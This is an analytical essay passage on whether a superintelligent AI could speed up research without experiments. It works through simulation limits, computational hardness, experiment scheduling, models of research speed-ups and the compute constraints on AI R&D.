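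The rule that only new observations count also grows more useful as thinking becomes easier. Suppose the existing data reject 99.9% of false hypotheses. Someone who proposes ten hypotheses will almost never be misled, but an AI system that proposes a million can expect about a thousand false ones to fit, and the one that fits best may well be among them. A partial remedy is to hide some of the data while forming hypotheses and then test them on the hidden part. The scientists in Yudkowsky's story do this when they show students only the first 32 rows of the message and ask them to predict the other 224. But the hidden data become a slightly less independent test each time someone revises a hypothesis after a failed prediction. Favouring simple theories also helps, and Einstein's theory, which had no adjustable parameters, did well by that standard.

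A builder can sometimes proceed without deciding which hypothesis is right. If Anyone Builds It points out that early GPS satellites carried one clock setting with Einstein's correction and another without it, so that the system would work either way. The website suggests that an AI system could likewise take its ten best guesses and build a device that works under all of them. This is a good way to skip one test, but it works poorly for a chain of them, because with ten possibilities at each of six links, the device would have to work for a million combinations.

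All of this concerns a mind with very little information, and titotal grants that a real AI system would have far more. It could read the laws of physics in an encyclopedia. The value of existing data to such a system depends on whether someone has already measured the relevant quantity. The Mercury observations could settle the matter because astronomers had, for other reasons, recorded its position with great precision for centuries.

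### Simulation

If the laws are known, a researcher can calculate what they imply instead of observing it. Robots already learn some of their movements in simulation. But the calculation may take far longer than the event it predicts.

Researchers in Titotal's own field constantly face this problem. Physicists know the equation that governs the electrons in a crystal, but an exact description has to assign a value to every combination of positions the electrons could occupy. In table salt, one sodium atom and one chlorine atom have 28 electrons between them. If a computer represents space as a grid with ten points in each direction, each electron has 1,000 possible positions, and the 28 together have 1,000²⁸, or 10⁸⁴, combinations, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

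Physicists therefore approximate. The most popular method replaces the individual electrons with their overall density, and the computation it needs grows roughly with the cube of the number of electrons. Its simplest form is often wrong by a factor of two or more about the band gap, which determines the colour of an LED and what a solar cell can absorb. A more accurate method, called GW, needs computation that grows with the fourth power of the number of electrons. In a comparison from 2006, its band gaps were still off by about 7% for calcium oxide, 8% for diamond and 11% for zinc oxide.

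The table shows what these growth rates mean on one supercomputer if a calculation for 100 electrons takes one minute with the quick method and 100 minutes with GW.

| Electrons | Simple density method | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 1.9 years |
| 10,000 | 1.9 years | 19,000 years |

These costs grow far more slowly than an exponential. A computer a million times faster could handle about 32 times as many electrons with GW. But its results would still have GW's errors, including the one for diamond, because speed doesn't correct an approximation.

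Better approximations may exist. Predicting how a protein folds once looked just as hopeless to calculate from the underlying physics, but Google DeepMind's AlphaFold then outperformed the older methods by a wide margin. It learned from the structures of a great many proteins, which laboratories had determined one by one over decades. AlphaFold is therefore a very good internal check that depends on a large stock of earlier experiments. Where no comparable stock exists, nobody can say in advance how well the same approach will work.

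An approximate simulation is useful even when it is too inaccurate to settle a question. Researchers looking for a new material may start with thousands of candidates, discard about 90% of them with a rough calculation, apply a slower one to the rest, and make only the last few in a laboratory. If each of two calculations passes one false candidate in ten and their errors are independent, only one false candidate in a hundred passes both. But if both calculations leave out the same effect, they will make the same mistakes, and the second will add little.

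A simulation also needs measurements of the particular case. A perfect solution of the equation for pure silicon wouldn't give the properties of one specific block, which also depend on its impurities, its temperature and the pressure on it.

No realistic measurement is accurate enough to predict a chaotic system for long, because small uncertainties grow exponentially. In the simulated system, for instance, a million times more accuracy allowed only 25 further steps of prediction. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, written for the research group AI Impacts, use this to argue that some abilities have a limit that intelligence cannot raise. Beyond about ten days, for example, detailed simulations of the atmosphere predict the weather worse than historical averages for the same place. Better instruments would extend this period a little, but quantum physics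 limits how small the uncertainty can be, and in a chaotic system even atomic-scale uncertainty can grow large surprisingly soon.

Heninger and Johnson note that the statistics of a chaotic system often remain predictable even when its exact path is not. A meteorologist cannot forecast the weather on a particular day next July, for example, but can say how warm the month will probably be. In some chaotic systems, however, the statistics also shift unpredictably.

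Chaos is a weaker argument for the necessity of experiments than it first appears. It limits forecasts, but running an experiment doesn't restore the lost predictability, because the next run will go differently. Most scientific questions are also about averages. To find out whether a drug works, for example, researchers need the average difference between two groups of patients, not the exact state of one patient's cells next month. Gwern adds, citing John von Neumann, that people can often control what they cannot predict. But control requires acting on the system and observing the result.

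A better reason for experiments is that exact simulation can require too much computation. A laboratory can measure a crystal's band gap even when no ordinary computer could calculate it exactly. In such cases, the experiment and the calculation would give the same number, but the experiment takes fewer resources. Quantum computers can represent some of these systems directly, so they may eventually change this comparison.

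### Does computational hardness limit thinking?

Some of the problems that block an exact simulation are what computer scientists call hard, meaning there is strong reason to think that no program can solve all their cases efficiently. Examples of hard problems include finding the shortest route through many cities and choosing the most valuable set of items that fits in a bag. For many of them, a proposed answer is easy to check, but nobody knows an efficient way to find one.

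Keith Adams, who helped start Facebook's AI research lab, wrote *“Intelligence” is not a technical term. Hardness is* (2025) for the firm Pebblebed. He argues that debates about superintelligence rest on the word "intelligence", which has no technical definition, so nobody can derive theorems from it. There are theorems about hardness, and they apply to every program, however clever. He expects hard problems to limit AI systems much as they limit people, and proposes that anyone who wants to restrain AI should build barriers out of such problems, as cryptographers do.

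In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern replies to Naam that such difficulty usually concerns exact answers in the worst case. This reply also applies to Adams. Few practical problems require such answers. Programs have found the exact shortest route for one set of 85,900 cities, and companies routinely solve logic puzzles with millions of variables, although the worst cases of such puzzles are intractable. Sometimes it is easiest to change the problem. For example, a warehouse robot that sees poorly can follow white lines painted on the floor. Chess and Go are also hard in the technical sense, but programs play both far better than people without playing perfectly.

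*10 quick takes about AGI* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, claims that the theory of hardness implies nothing practical about the limits of AI. In the comments, its author gives the example of computer chips, which engineers design all the time, though someone who didn't know that might guess it would take an impossible amount of trial and error.

Cryptographers pick their problems at random from a family they believe to be hard on average, so that shortcuts will fail. This makes cryptography Adams's best example but also an unusual one, since scientific questions aren't chosen for their difficulty. Some are hard anyway, as the electrons in salt show. Adams also concedes that the field's central conjecture, that some problems with easily checked answers are hard to solve, remains unproved, so much of the hardness he describes is well supported but not proved.

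AI systems have started to replace some of that belief with proof. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, which Leslie Valiant had conjectured in 1979. The conjecture concerns two numbers calculated from a square table. For a table with *a* and *b* in the first row and *c* and *d* in the second, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For a table of 13 rows and columns, both are sums of more than six billion products. The determinant has a fast shortcut, but the new proofs establish that the permanent has no comparable one. The number of additions and multiplications it requires grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size. According to *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026), the two proofs give slightly different lower bounds on that number, both well below the roughly 2ⁿ operations that the best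 known method uses for a table with *n* rows.

This is the kind of limit Adams has in mind, and it also applies to the systems that proved it. Gwern's objection still holds here too. Computer scientists have known since the early 2000s how to closely approximate the permanent quickly for tables without negative numbers.

The lack of a known fast method does not prove that a problem is hard, as two results from the same week show. The fast Fourier transform is a standard procedure for splitting a signal into its frequencies, and for sixty years the best version anyone had took about *n* × log *n* steps. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that OpenAI found a method that takes only about *n* × √(log *n*) steps and proved that no method of the same general type can do better. OpenAI also proved that multiplying two square tables of numbers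 can be done in a number of steps that grows as the size to the power 2.25, compared with the cube for the textbook method. Doubling the size therefore multiplies the work by about 4.8 instead of 8.

The dispute about hardness has little to do with whether AI needs experiments, because hardness limits progress on problems that reasoning could settle in principle. A solution to a routing problem is difficult to find but trivial to check. The reverse can be true of an empirical question. Listing five possible causes of a disease may take a minute, but it may be impossible to work out which is right by calculation alone.

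OpenAI's result on multiplication also shows how quickly a question about AI itself comes to need an experiment as well as a proof. Training a model consists largely of multiplying large tables of numbers, so a faster method could make AI development cheaper. The proof guarantees that the new method needs fewer operations once the tables are large enough. But developers have to run it to find out whether it saves time at the sizes they use, because that depends on the method's overhead and the design of the chips.

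## How many experiments are needed and how long they take

When thinking cannot settle a question, a researcher has to run tests. The delay depends less on the total number of tests than on how many have to wait for an earlier result. Suppose again that a chain has six links with ten rival hypotheses at each, and that every test takes two weeks.

A researcher who tests one hypothesis at a time needs at most 60 tests and 120 weeks, or more than two years. Testing all ten rival hypotheses at each link together cuts this to 12 weeks, because only the six links have to be tested in sequence. Finishing in two weeks requires testing every complete chain at once, which takes a million experiments.

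Other plans fall between these two and test a block of two or three links together. The table also shows what each plan requires if each link has only two rival hypotheses.

| Links tested together | Total time | Tests with ten rivals per link | Tests with two rivals per link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 weeks | 60 | 12 |
| 2 | 6 weeks | 300 | 12 |
| 3 | 4 weeks | 2,000 | 16 |
| 6 | 2 weeks | 1,000,000 | 64 |

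Running more tests at once shortens the wait, but the number of tests needed then grows exponentially again. With ten rival hypotheses at each step, cutting the time from 12 weeks to six takes five times as many tests, and cutting it from four weeks to two takes 500 times as many.

The last column shows how much good judgement helps. If thinking has already cut the rivals to two at each link, testing the links in pairs halves the time without adding tests, and 64 tests settle the whole chain in two weeks. Each test takes as long as before, but running the later tests before the earlier results are in now takes far fewer extra tests. The number of tests in the two-week plan still grows exponentially with the length of the chain, and at twenty links it would again exceed a million.

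Some tests can't start early, no matter how many resources are available. A chemist cannot test drugs against a protein that nobody has identified, and a surprising result often suggests hypotheses that nobody had considered. If every link in a chain has to wait for the result of the one before it, the minimum time is the number of links multiplied by the time each test takes.

Product designers face the same choice, and both testing and waiting cost them money. Loch, Terwiesch and Thomke (2001), in *Parallel and Sequential Testing of Design Alternatives*, worked out the cheapest plan for a single question with N candidate answers, where each test costs c and each round of waiting costs w. If the candidates are equally likely, the best plan has up to k rounds, where k is the largest whole number for which k × (k + 1) is no more than 2Nc/w. With 100 candidates, $1,000 per test and $10,000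 per round of waiting, k is four, and the batches contain 40, 30, 20 and 10 candidates. The expected cost is $85,000, compared with $110,000 for testing everything at once and about $556,000 for testing one candidate at a time.

It therefore makes sense to run tests in sequence when they are expensive and in parallel when they are slow. When drug companies learned to make and test compounds cheaply, they went from five or ten compounds per round to hundreds or thousands. In the example, if each round of waiting costs $100,000 instead of $10,000, the cheapest plan is to test all 100 candidates at once. An AI system that thinks thousands of times faster than people would presumably spend a lot to avoid each week of waiting. If its judgement were the same as people's, it would probably run more experiments per discovery than they do.

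In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected GPT-5, an OpenAI model, to a robotic laboratory at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. They wanted to find a cheaper recipe for making proteins with the contents of broken-up cells instead of living ones. GPT-5 chose the mixtures, the robots made and measured them, and GPT-5 used the results to choose the next batch. The laboratory tested 29,527 mixtures in six rounds over six months. The cost per gram of protein fell to $422, which is 40% below the best published recipe.

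Each mixture has to react for about 20 hours. The reactions would have taken 67 years if run one after another, but six rounds would need only five days if all the reactions in a round ran at the same time. The project took about 36 times as long. The robots had to process 480 plates, and people had to fix imprecise dispensing, buy ingredients that GPT-5 had asked for, and improve the cell extract and the DNA template. A better-organised laboratory could have finished much sooner without speeding up any of the reactions. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers protein synthesis cost*, GPT-5 needed only three rounds to set the new record once it had a computer, a web browser and the relevant papers, although the better extract and template arrived at the same time.

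### How much faster a better chooser is

Luuk calculates how much faster a better mind would be if its only advantage were in choosing what to test. In his model, the researcher tests one hypothesis at a time from a pool. A share rₚ of the pool is productive, which means that testing one of those hypotheses brings progress. The researcher's ability, β, is the chance of picking the best productive hypothesis outright. The rest of the time the researcher picks at random and succeeds with probability rₚ. The overall chance that a test succeeds is

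π = β + (1 − β) × rₚ.

Every test takes the same time for all researchers, so the speed-up of one researcher over another is the ratio of their values of π, the probability that a test succeeds. If one hypothesis in ten is productive, a researcher with β = 0.9 succeeds with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.91, and one with β = 0.1 succeeds with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. The first needs about 1.1 tests per success and the second about 5.3, so the speed-up is about 4.8.

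If half the pool is productive, the speed-up is only 1.7, because picking at random already works well. If one hypothesis in a hundred is productive, the speed-up is 8.3. As productive hypotheses get rarer, it approaches 0.9/0.1 = 9 but never exceeds it.

Luuk compared this formula with his simulation of scientific discovery, in which a researcher can test some hypotheses only after confirming others. He ran each of six settings 100 times at each level of ability and recorded how long the researcher took to make every improvement within reach. The table gives the average times, where one unit is the time a digital test takes and a physical test takes 100 units.

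| Setting | Ordinary researcher (β = 0.1) | Superintelligent researcher (β = 0.9) | Perfect chooser (β = 1) | Speed-up, superintelligent over ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most knowledge in place, no useless hypotheses added | 22 | 12.2 | 11.4 | 1.8 |
| Most knowledge in place, three useless hypotheses per real one | 97.8 | 13.1 | 11.7 | 7.5 |
| Digital, little knowledge, nine useless per real one | 90.3 | 10.5 | 9.4 | 8.6 |
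| The same with approval delays | 146 | 51.5 | 50.3 | 2.8 |
| Physical, little knowledge, nine useless per real one | 8,753 | 979 | 902 | 8.9 |
| The same with approval delays | 10,093 | 1,846 | 1,732 | 5.5 |

All the speed-ups are below the ceiling of nine. In the settings with approval delays, ten hypotheses on which many others depend take 20 times as long to test in the digital case and five times as long in the physical one. These delays slow the superintelligent researcher more than the ordinary one. In the digital case, the superintelligent researcher's time rises almost fivefold and the ordinary researcher's by only 60%, because the ordinary researcher was already spending most of the time on useless tests without them.

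The perfect chooser needs 902 units of time in the physical setting and 9.4 in the digital one. It runs about nine tests in both, so the gap comes mostly from Luuk's assumption that each physical test takes 100 times as long. The two settings are not quite comparable, because the hypotheses also interact more strongly in the physical one. If a physical test takes two weeks, the ordinary researcher finishes in about 3.4 years, the superintelligent one in about 20 weeks and the perfect chooser in 18.

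Luuk uses these results to pose a dilemma for people who expect a fast takeoff. A large speed-up requires many useless hypotheses, because otherwise even a researcher who chooses badly does well. But useless hypotheses raise the speed-up by slowing the ordinary researcher down. In the first two rows, the speed-up rises from 1.8 to 7.5 while the superintelligent researcher gets slightly slower. This is a good reply to anyone who infers a short takeoff from a large speed-up. It fails when tests are quick, because nine one-hour tests take only nine hours.

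The ceiling of nine is weaker than it looks because it follows from how Luuk defines and sets β, which nobody has measured for real scientists. When he sets the weaker researcher's β at 0.0009, the ceiling becomes 1,000, and the simulated speed-up in the physical setting reaches 82. The formula does imply a measurable limit, because the chance of success can't exceed one. If one in ten of a laboratory's experiments brings progress now, better choices alone can speed up its progress at most tenfold.

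The simulated researcher also never runs two tests at once. If an ordinary researcher could test the whole pool together, the useless tests would cost money but no time, and ability would matter much less for speed. Luuk replies that this takes resources and permissions, and that links which depend on one another must still be tested in sequence. But the second point implies that the number of dependent links determines how fast such a laboratory works, and his speed-ups don't measure this.

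### Getting more out of each test

In Luuk's model, a better mind can't shorten a test, combine it with another or replace it with a different one. He calls the fixed test time the model's strongest assumption and defends it by arguing that a new experimental method is itself a hypothesis, which somebody has to test at the old speed.

That makes the first use of a new method slow, but the researcher has to develop and check it only once. Suppose this takes ten weeks and cuts each test from two weeks to one day. A researcher who tests one hypothesis at a time has saved time overall by the sixth test, and finishes 60 tests in about 19 weeks instead of 120. The method saves only about a week if the researcher tests all ten rival hypotheses at each link together, because there are only six rounds to shorten. Faster instruments therefore save the most time on long chains. Luuk accepts that better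 instruments could make later tests much faster and that his simulation leaves this out.

The companion website to If Anyone Builds It uses the Human Genome Project as an example of people finding and removing the bottlenecks in their own research. Its planners expected it to take 15 years and $3 billion. The scientists finished two years early and $300 million under budget, after mapping most of the genome in the last two years with better methods and equipment. If they did more than half the work in those two years, they worked at least 5.5 times as fast as in the eleven years before, but the whole project still took only 13% less time than planned. A faster thinker might have developed the better methods much earlier, though part of that development was testing.

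A researcher can also reduce the number of tests if each one can cover any group of rival hypotheses and show whether the true one is among them. Four such tests, run at the same time, can identify the true hypothesis out of ten. The researcher numbers the rivals in binary and includes in each test those with a 1 at a particular digit, so the results give the digits of the true hypothesis's number. Six links then need 24 tests instead of 60, still in 12 weeks. If the researcher could test groups of complete chains in the same way, twenty simultaneous tests would be enough, and the number of tests would no longer grow exponentially with the number of links.

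Very few real experiments can do that, because a single test would have to show whether the truth lies in an arbitrary collection of half a million chains. Smaller versions are realistic. For example, a chemist can put ten compounds into one dish if they don't interfere with each other. The website suggests ordering a single bacterium whose genes make all the drugs a researcher wants to try, instead of ordering the drugs one by one. It also mentions that engineers pack space probes with as many experiments as possible and with general equipment they can control remotely, because launching another probe is expensive.

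Luuk argues that more informative experiments would help little because his perfect chooser already runs close to the minimum number of tests. But that minimum is about nine only because each simulated test settles one hypothesis. If one experiment could settle three, three experiments might be enough.

Another proposal on the website is to run many quick, unreliable tests in place of one slow, reliable one. If a one-day test gives the wrong answer 20% of the time, a majority vote of nine copies run at once is wrong only about 2% of the time, still in one day. This works only if the errors are independent. Smith and colleagues screened their mixtures in tiny wells and then tried the best ones in larger containers. One recipe made three times as much protein as another in plates with 96 wells, but slightly less than the other in 2-millilitre tubes, which probably let in more oxygen. Repeating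 the plate test would not have revealed this difference.

Some writers think a superintelligent system could skip most tests. Thane Ruthenis argues in the online essay *Hands-On Experience Is Not Magic* that trial and error is useful only for learning how a domain works, so someone who already knows that gains nothing from practice. A person who has just learned the rules of noughts and crosses can see at once that the centre square is a good opening move. In the discussion below the essay, Ruthenis adds that engineers could in principle build a rocket that works the first time by learning the relevant physics from small experiments, including some unrelated to rockets. They rarely do this because it usually costs far more.

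One commenter replies that no theory can predict a pinball's path on a table whose dents nobody has measured. A clever player could measure the surface and bumpers with a modest number of shots, rather than the thousands of games a person would need, but would still have to measure them. Ruthenis agrees that the information has to come from somewhere, but thinks existing data contain more of it than people have extracted. They disagree mainly about how many measurements are still needed. A good illustration of the stakes, from the discussion, is whether a superintelligence would compress 500 years of research into five weeks or into 50 years.

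### Proteins, drugs and chips

Protein design is a recent case in which AI has made the thinking fast but testing is still necessary. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that its general-purpose GPT-6 models can design new proteins. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* describes laboratory tests of small proteins meant to attach to five targets. GPT-6.2 designed the shapes, while specialised biology models supplied sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and helped choose which candidates to make. Of 322 candidates, 35 (about 11%) attached to their target, according to Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026). One target accounted for 18 of the successes and another for only one.

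That means 89% of the candidates failed in the laboratory after passing every check on the computer. The false-pass rate f is a different figure, because it also takes into account the bad designs that the checks rejected. Suppose that one design in 10,000 works and that the checks pass one bad design in 1,000. Among 10,000 designs, about ten bad ones and the good one pass. Because good designs are so rare, the success rate in the laboratory is about 9%, even though f is only 0.001.

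The 11% success rate also slows research less than it might seem, because a laboratory can test candidates side by side. If each has an 11% chance of working, a batch of 20 contains at least one success about 90% of the time. Choosing better candidates could cut the number of tests by a factor of up to nine, but it would save little time, since one round is usually enough either way.

The success rate also depends heavily on how far the design departs from something that already works. When OpenAI asked for new versions of the target-binding parts of six small antibodies, 128 of 182 designs attached to their target. Of the new sequences for existing small proteins, 75 of 88 succeeded against one target and 8 of 59 against another.

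Finding a molecule that attaches to a target is only an early step in developing a drug. Luuk gives typical times for the other steps: days to weeks to synthesise a compound, weeks to months to test its toxicity, years for clinical trials and decades to observe long-term effects. Faster thinking affects these times very little. The research institute Biohub reports that its computer search for proteins that attach to five cancer and immunology targets took days instead of months. If such a search used to take three months of a ten-year project, this shortens the project by about 2%.

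Spending more money to enroll more participants can shorten some clinical trials. A vaccine trial has to continue until enough participants have caught the disease for researchers to compare the vaccinated and unvaccinated groups. If the trial needs 150 cases and 1% of participants catch the disease each year, it takes six months with 30,000 participants and three months with 60,000. But a trial testing whether a treatment stops a cancer from returning within five years takes at least five years, however many patients join.

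Researchers often look for an earlier sign that predicts the outcome, such as a change in the blood. Relying on an unreliable sign can be dangerous. In the 1980s doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because they thought this would prevent deaths. In a large trial, more patients died on two of the drugs than on a placebo. A reliable early sign can speed up every later trial that uses it, but showing that it is reliable usually takes at least one slow trial.

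Better chips are one way AI could improve itself, but chips are another physical product that takes a long time to make. A factory takes roughly three months to make an advanced processor, in many hundreds of steps. If a designer finds a flaw in the finished chip, a corrected version takes about three more months, so ten rounds of correction would take two and a half years.

Engineers avoid most of these rounds by simulating a circuit before having it made, and they can put several test designs on one silicon wafer. Simulation is an excellent internal check for logic errors, because the designers themselves decided what the circuit should do. It is much weaker for a new manufacturing process, where the result depends on how materials behave at a scale of a few atoms. An AI system could therefore probably speed up chip design far more than the development of new ways to make chips.

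### When only part of the work gets faster

A shopping example on the website shows why a faster mind doesn't speed up research in proportion. A shopper spends two hours travelling by horse and one hour choosing items in the store. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the total from three hours to 72 minutes, making the trip 2.5 times as fast. Even instant travel would make it only three times as fast. In general, if a share s of the total time shrinks to nothing, the whole becomes 1/(1 − s) times as fast. A research project that spends half its time on thinking can therefore at most double its speed through faster thought.

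The share s is hard to measure. Loch and colleagues cite an older finding that research and development teams spent on average 77% of their time on experiments and analysis. If all of that time were spent waiting, infinitely fast thought would make the teams only 1.3 times as fast. But analysis is largely thinking, and many experiments involve handwork that a robot could do faster, so the real limit on the speedup is higher.

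The economist Benjamin Jones works out a version of this limit for money in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). He treats research as a large set of tasks and the rate of progress as an average of how much researchers get done on each. The average gives extra weight to low values, so doing a lot of one task makes up poorly for doing little of another. A parameter θ sets the strength of this effect. At θ = 1 it is an ordinary average, and a huge gain on one task pulls up the whole. At θ = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which also gives the average speed of a trip whose equal-length parts are travelled at different speeds. If two equally important inputs both start at 1 and one grows without limit, the harmonic mean only rises from 1 towards 2.

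Jones's main example has θ = −1 and one third of the research budget going to machines. If the machines became infinitely productive at the tasks they already do, progress per dollar would rise by a factor of 2.25, or 1.5 × 1.5. The first 1.5 arises because the machine tasks no longer limit average productivity, and the second because their third of the budget can go to the remaining tasks. But many research machines are microscopes, centrifuges or particle accelerators, which smarter software doesn't make infinitely productive. If AI covers only half of the machine tasks, the factor is 1.44.

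Much larger gains are possible when AI also takes over tasks that people do now. The table gives the upper limit, assuming machines are infinitely productive at everything they do.

| Share of human research tasks that AI takes over | Largest possible increase in progress per dollar |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 90% | 225 times |

Under these assumptions, the range of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does any one of them. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has imagined millions of AI geniuses in a data centre, working at 10 to 100 times human speed. Jones calculates that they could not speed up progress tenfold if computers still could not do about half of the tasks that human researchers do now.

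There is suggestive evidence that θ is around −1. Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Jones earlier estimated it for hundreds of scientific and technological fields. The median was about −1, and θ was below zero in every field. But they measured how the members of a human team complement each other, which may be a poor guide to how people complement machines. Jones also points out that his computer does a calculation in a minute that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economists have not come to understand the economy dramatically faster. Similarly, he thinks AlphaFold, despite its success with protein structures, has not by itself sped up drug design very much.

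Jones's limits are too high in one respect, because he measures progress per dollar and a laboratory can't use the money it saves to make a six-week cell culture grow faster. If the remaining task is pure waiting, the second factor of 1.5 disappears, and the limit in the first example falls from 2.25 to 1.5. The limits are too low in another respect, because Jones keeps the list of tasks fixed, as Luuk keeps the test time fixed. An AI system in his model can perform a task faster but can't make it unnecessary.

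Jones expects the effect to differ greatly between fields. In pure mathematics or software design, where nearly all the work is thinking, he finds that a superintelligence could seemingly speed up progress enormously. In drug development or particle physics, where experiments are a large share of the tasks, he thinks progress may accelerate only modestly. AI research lies somewhere in between, since most of its experiments are training runs, which need no lab work but still take time and many chips.

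## Experiments in AI research and the computing power they use

An AI developer tests most ideas by training a model and measuring how well it performs. Training feeds the model a large amount of text, cut into word fragments called tokens, and adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, until the model predicts the next token well. Researchers call the remaining prediction error the loss, and a program can measure it as soon as a run ends.

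The experiments range from cheap trials to tests that need the outside world:

- In a small training run, researchers try an idea on a miniature model with less text. The computation grows with the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens, so a model with a tenth of the parameters and a tenth of the text costs about a hundredth as much.
- In an ablation, researchers remove one component from a working recipe and train the model again, to see how much that component contributed.
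- A run near full scale shows whether a recipe still works at about the size the developer plans to release.
- Some tests need people or data from outside the company, for example to find out whether customers get more done with a new model.

Small training runs are fast, but larger ones are slow even though they are also digital. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that the largest runs take three months or more. Tests with users also vary widely in length. Detecting whether a change raises the share of answers that users approve from 50% to 51% requires about 40,000 users in each of two groups. A company with a popular chatbot can reach enough users within a day, but measuring whether customers still rely on the model after six months takes six months.

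Henry Josephson's team at the University of Chicago ran a typical set of small tests, described in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025). The team built a version of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, with 165 million parameters instead of 1.5 billion, and compared its loss with and without particular components. They expressed each benefit as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a developer without the component would have to increase computing power to reach the same loss. Three components together gave a gain of about 3.5. One keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range, one records the order of the words, and one makes better use of the chip's memory.

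### Why computing power is usually the scarce input

A developer with unlimited chips could run thousands of such tests at once, but real developers have to ration theirs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research and development compute in 2024 for the final training runs of released models and the other 90% for experiments. Other researchers found similar proportions at Chinese companies.

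If a developer has nine times as much computing power for experiments as its final training run used, it could run nine full-size experiments, 900 at a hundredth of the size, or 9,000 at a thousandth. A chain of six links with ten rival hypotheses at each takes up to 60 tests. Running all 60 at full size would need almost seven times the available computing power, while running them at a hundredth of the size would use about 7% of it. So the number of hypotheses a developer can test depends mostly on how small an informative experiment can be.

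Experiments also have to share chips with the AI systems that do research. OpenAI reported in July 2026, as quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and that an AI system uses about 500,000 tokens to do a day of human work. If the systems were as good as expert researchers and all those tokens went to research, they would amount to about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, compared with the thousands that frontier developers employ.

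### Why small runs can mislead

Some improvements show up only in large models. Josephson's example is multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs to look back over earlier text. When researchers introduced it in 2019, they tested it mainly on small models, where memory was plentiful, and it seemed to do little. It later became important in much larger models, including Google's PaLM. A developer who screens ideas with small runs may therefore reject some that would help large models.

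Josephson estimates that perhaps 99% of the total gain from past advances came from those that need scale. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, gives gains of 10 to 50 times in large models and much less in small ones. But Josephson's team found few other large advances that need scale, apart from the transformer's derivatives, so the 99% comes largely from one invention. The team also sorted the advances partly by reading the literature and tested them at only one small size.

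*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares a modern transformer with the LSTM, an older design, as computing power increases. It finds that the improvements that help equally at every size produce only a small total gain. According to Cunningham and colleagues, it estimates progress at 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold a year for frontier models. Over four years, that is about 5-fold for small models and 39-fold for frontier models.

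*Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a review of optimizers (the procedures that adjust a model's parameters during training), lists three reasons why results change with size. The random noise in each adjustment may differ in larger models, larger datasets change how much the early and late parts of training matter, and spreading a run over many chips requires communication between them that a small run doesn't need. The learning rate, which is the size of each adjustment, is another difficulty. Developers often tune it on a small model and use a standard rule to carry it over to a large one, but extensive experiments in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cast doubt on this rule for large training runs.

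Some of the failures come from poorly run small experiments rather than a real effect of size. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) points out that small models are unusually hard to tune. Researchers commonly try a handful of settings, but they may need hundreds to see the regular pattern by which a model improves with scale. Small runs use little computing power, so a developer can run the extra trials. The paper also notes that small errors still add up when researchers extrapolate the loss to a much larger model.

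Extrapolating from shorter training runs can predict loss very accurately and still not show a developer which recipe is best. *ArchSpace* (2026) fitted a formula to shorter runs of two model designs, each with about a billion parameters, and used it to predict longer runs. For one design, the longest run used about 13 times as much text per parameter as any run used to fit the formula, and the predicted losses were still only about 1% off. But every recipe in the comparison ended within 1% of the lowest loss, so the error was about as large as the whole difference between recipes. The formula might still rank them correctly, because it overestimated the loss every time for that design. Even a perfect ranking by loss would not have identified the recipe with the best score on a benchmark of abilities, because that recipe did not have the lowest loss.

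### A formula for thinking and computing power

Economists describe how two inputs combine with a formula that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = (a·K^ρ + (1 − a)·L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of research, K is research compute and L is the amount of thinking, each measured relative to today, so all three now equal one. The weight a measures how much research compute matters at the starting point, and ρ (rho) measures how well one input can replace the other. Jones uses the same kind of average for research tasks, with θ in place of ρ.

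As with θ, a lower ρ means that a shortage of one input does more damage. At ρ = 0, the formula becomes Y = K^a × L^(1 − a), which economists call the Cobb-Douglas case. With a = 0.5, a hundred times as much thinking then makes research ten times as fast, and there is no upper limit. Any ρ below zero sets a limit, even if L grows forever. With ρ = −0.2 and K held at one, L^(−0.2) shrinks towards zero as L grows, leaving 0.5^(1/−0.2) = 0.5^(−5) = 32, so no amount of thinking can make research more than 32 times as fast. At ρ = −0.4, the limit is 0.5^(−2.5), or about 5.7.

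The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), is another way to express ρ: σ = 1/(1 − ρ). It is 0.83 at ρ = −0.2, 0.71 at ρ = −0.4 and one in the Cobb-Douglas case. Economists call two inputs complements if σ is below one and substitutes if it is above one.

The table shows the pace of research, relative to today, when thinking increases and research compute stays fixed, with a = 0.5.

| Amount of thinking, relative to today | ρ = −0.4 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = 0 |
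|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.38 | 1.40 | 1.41 |
| 4 times | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 10 times | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 times | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |
| 10,000 times | 5.3 | 15 | 100 |
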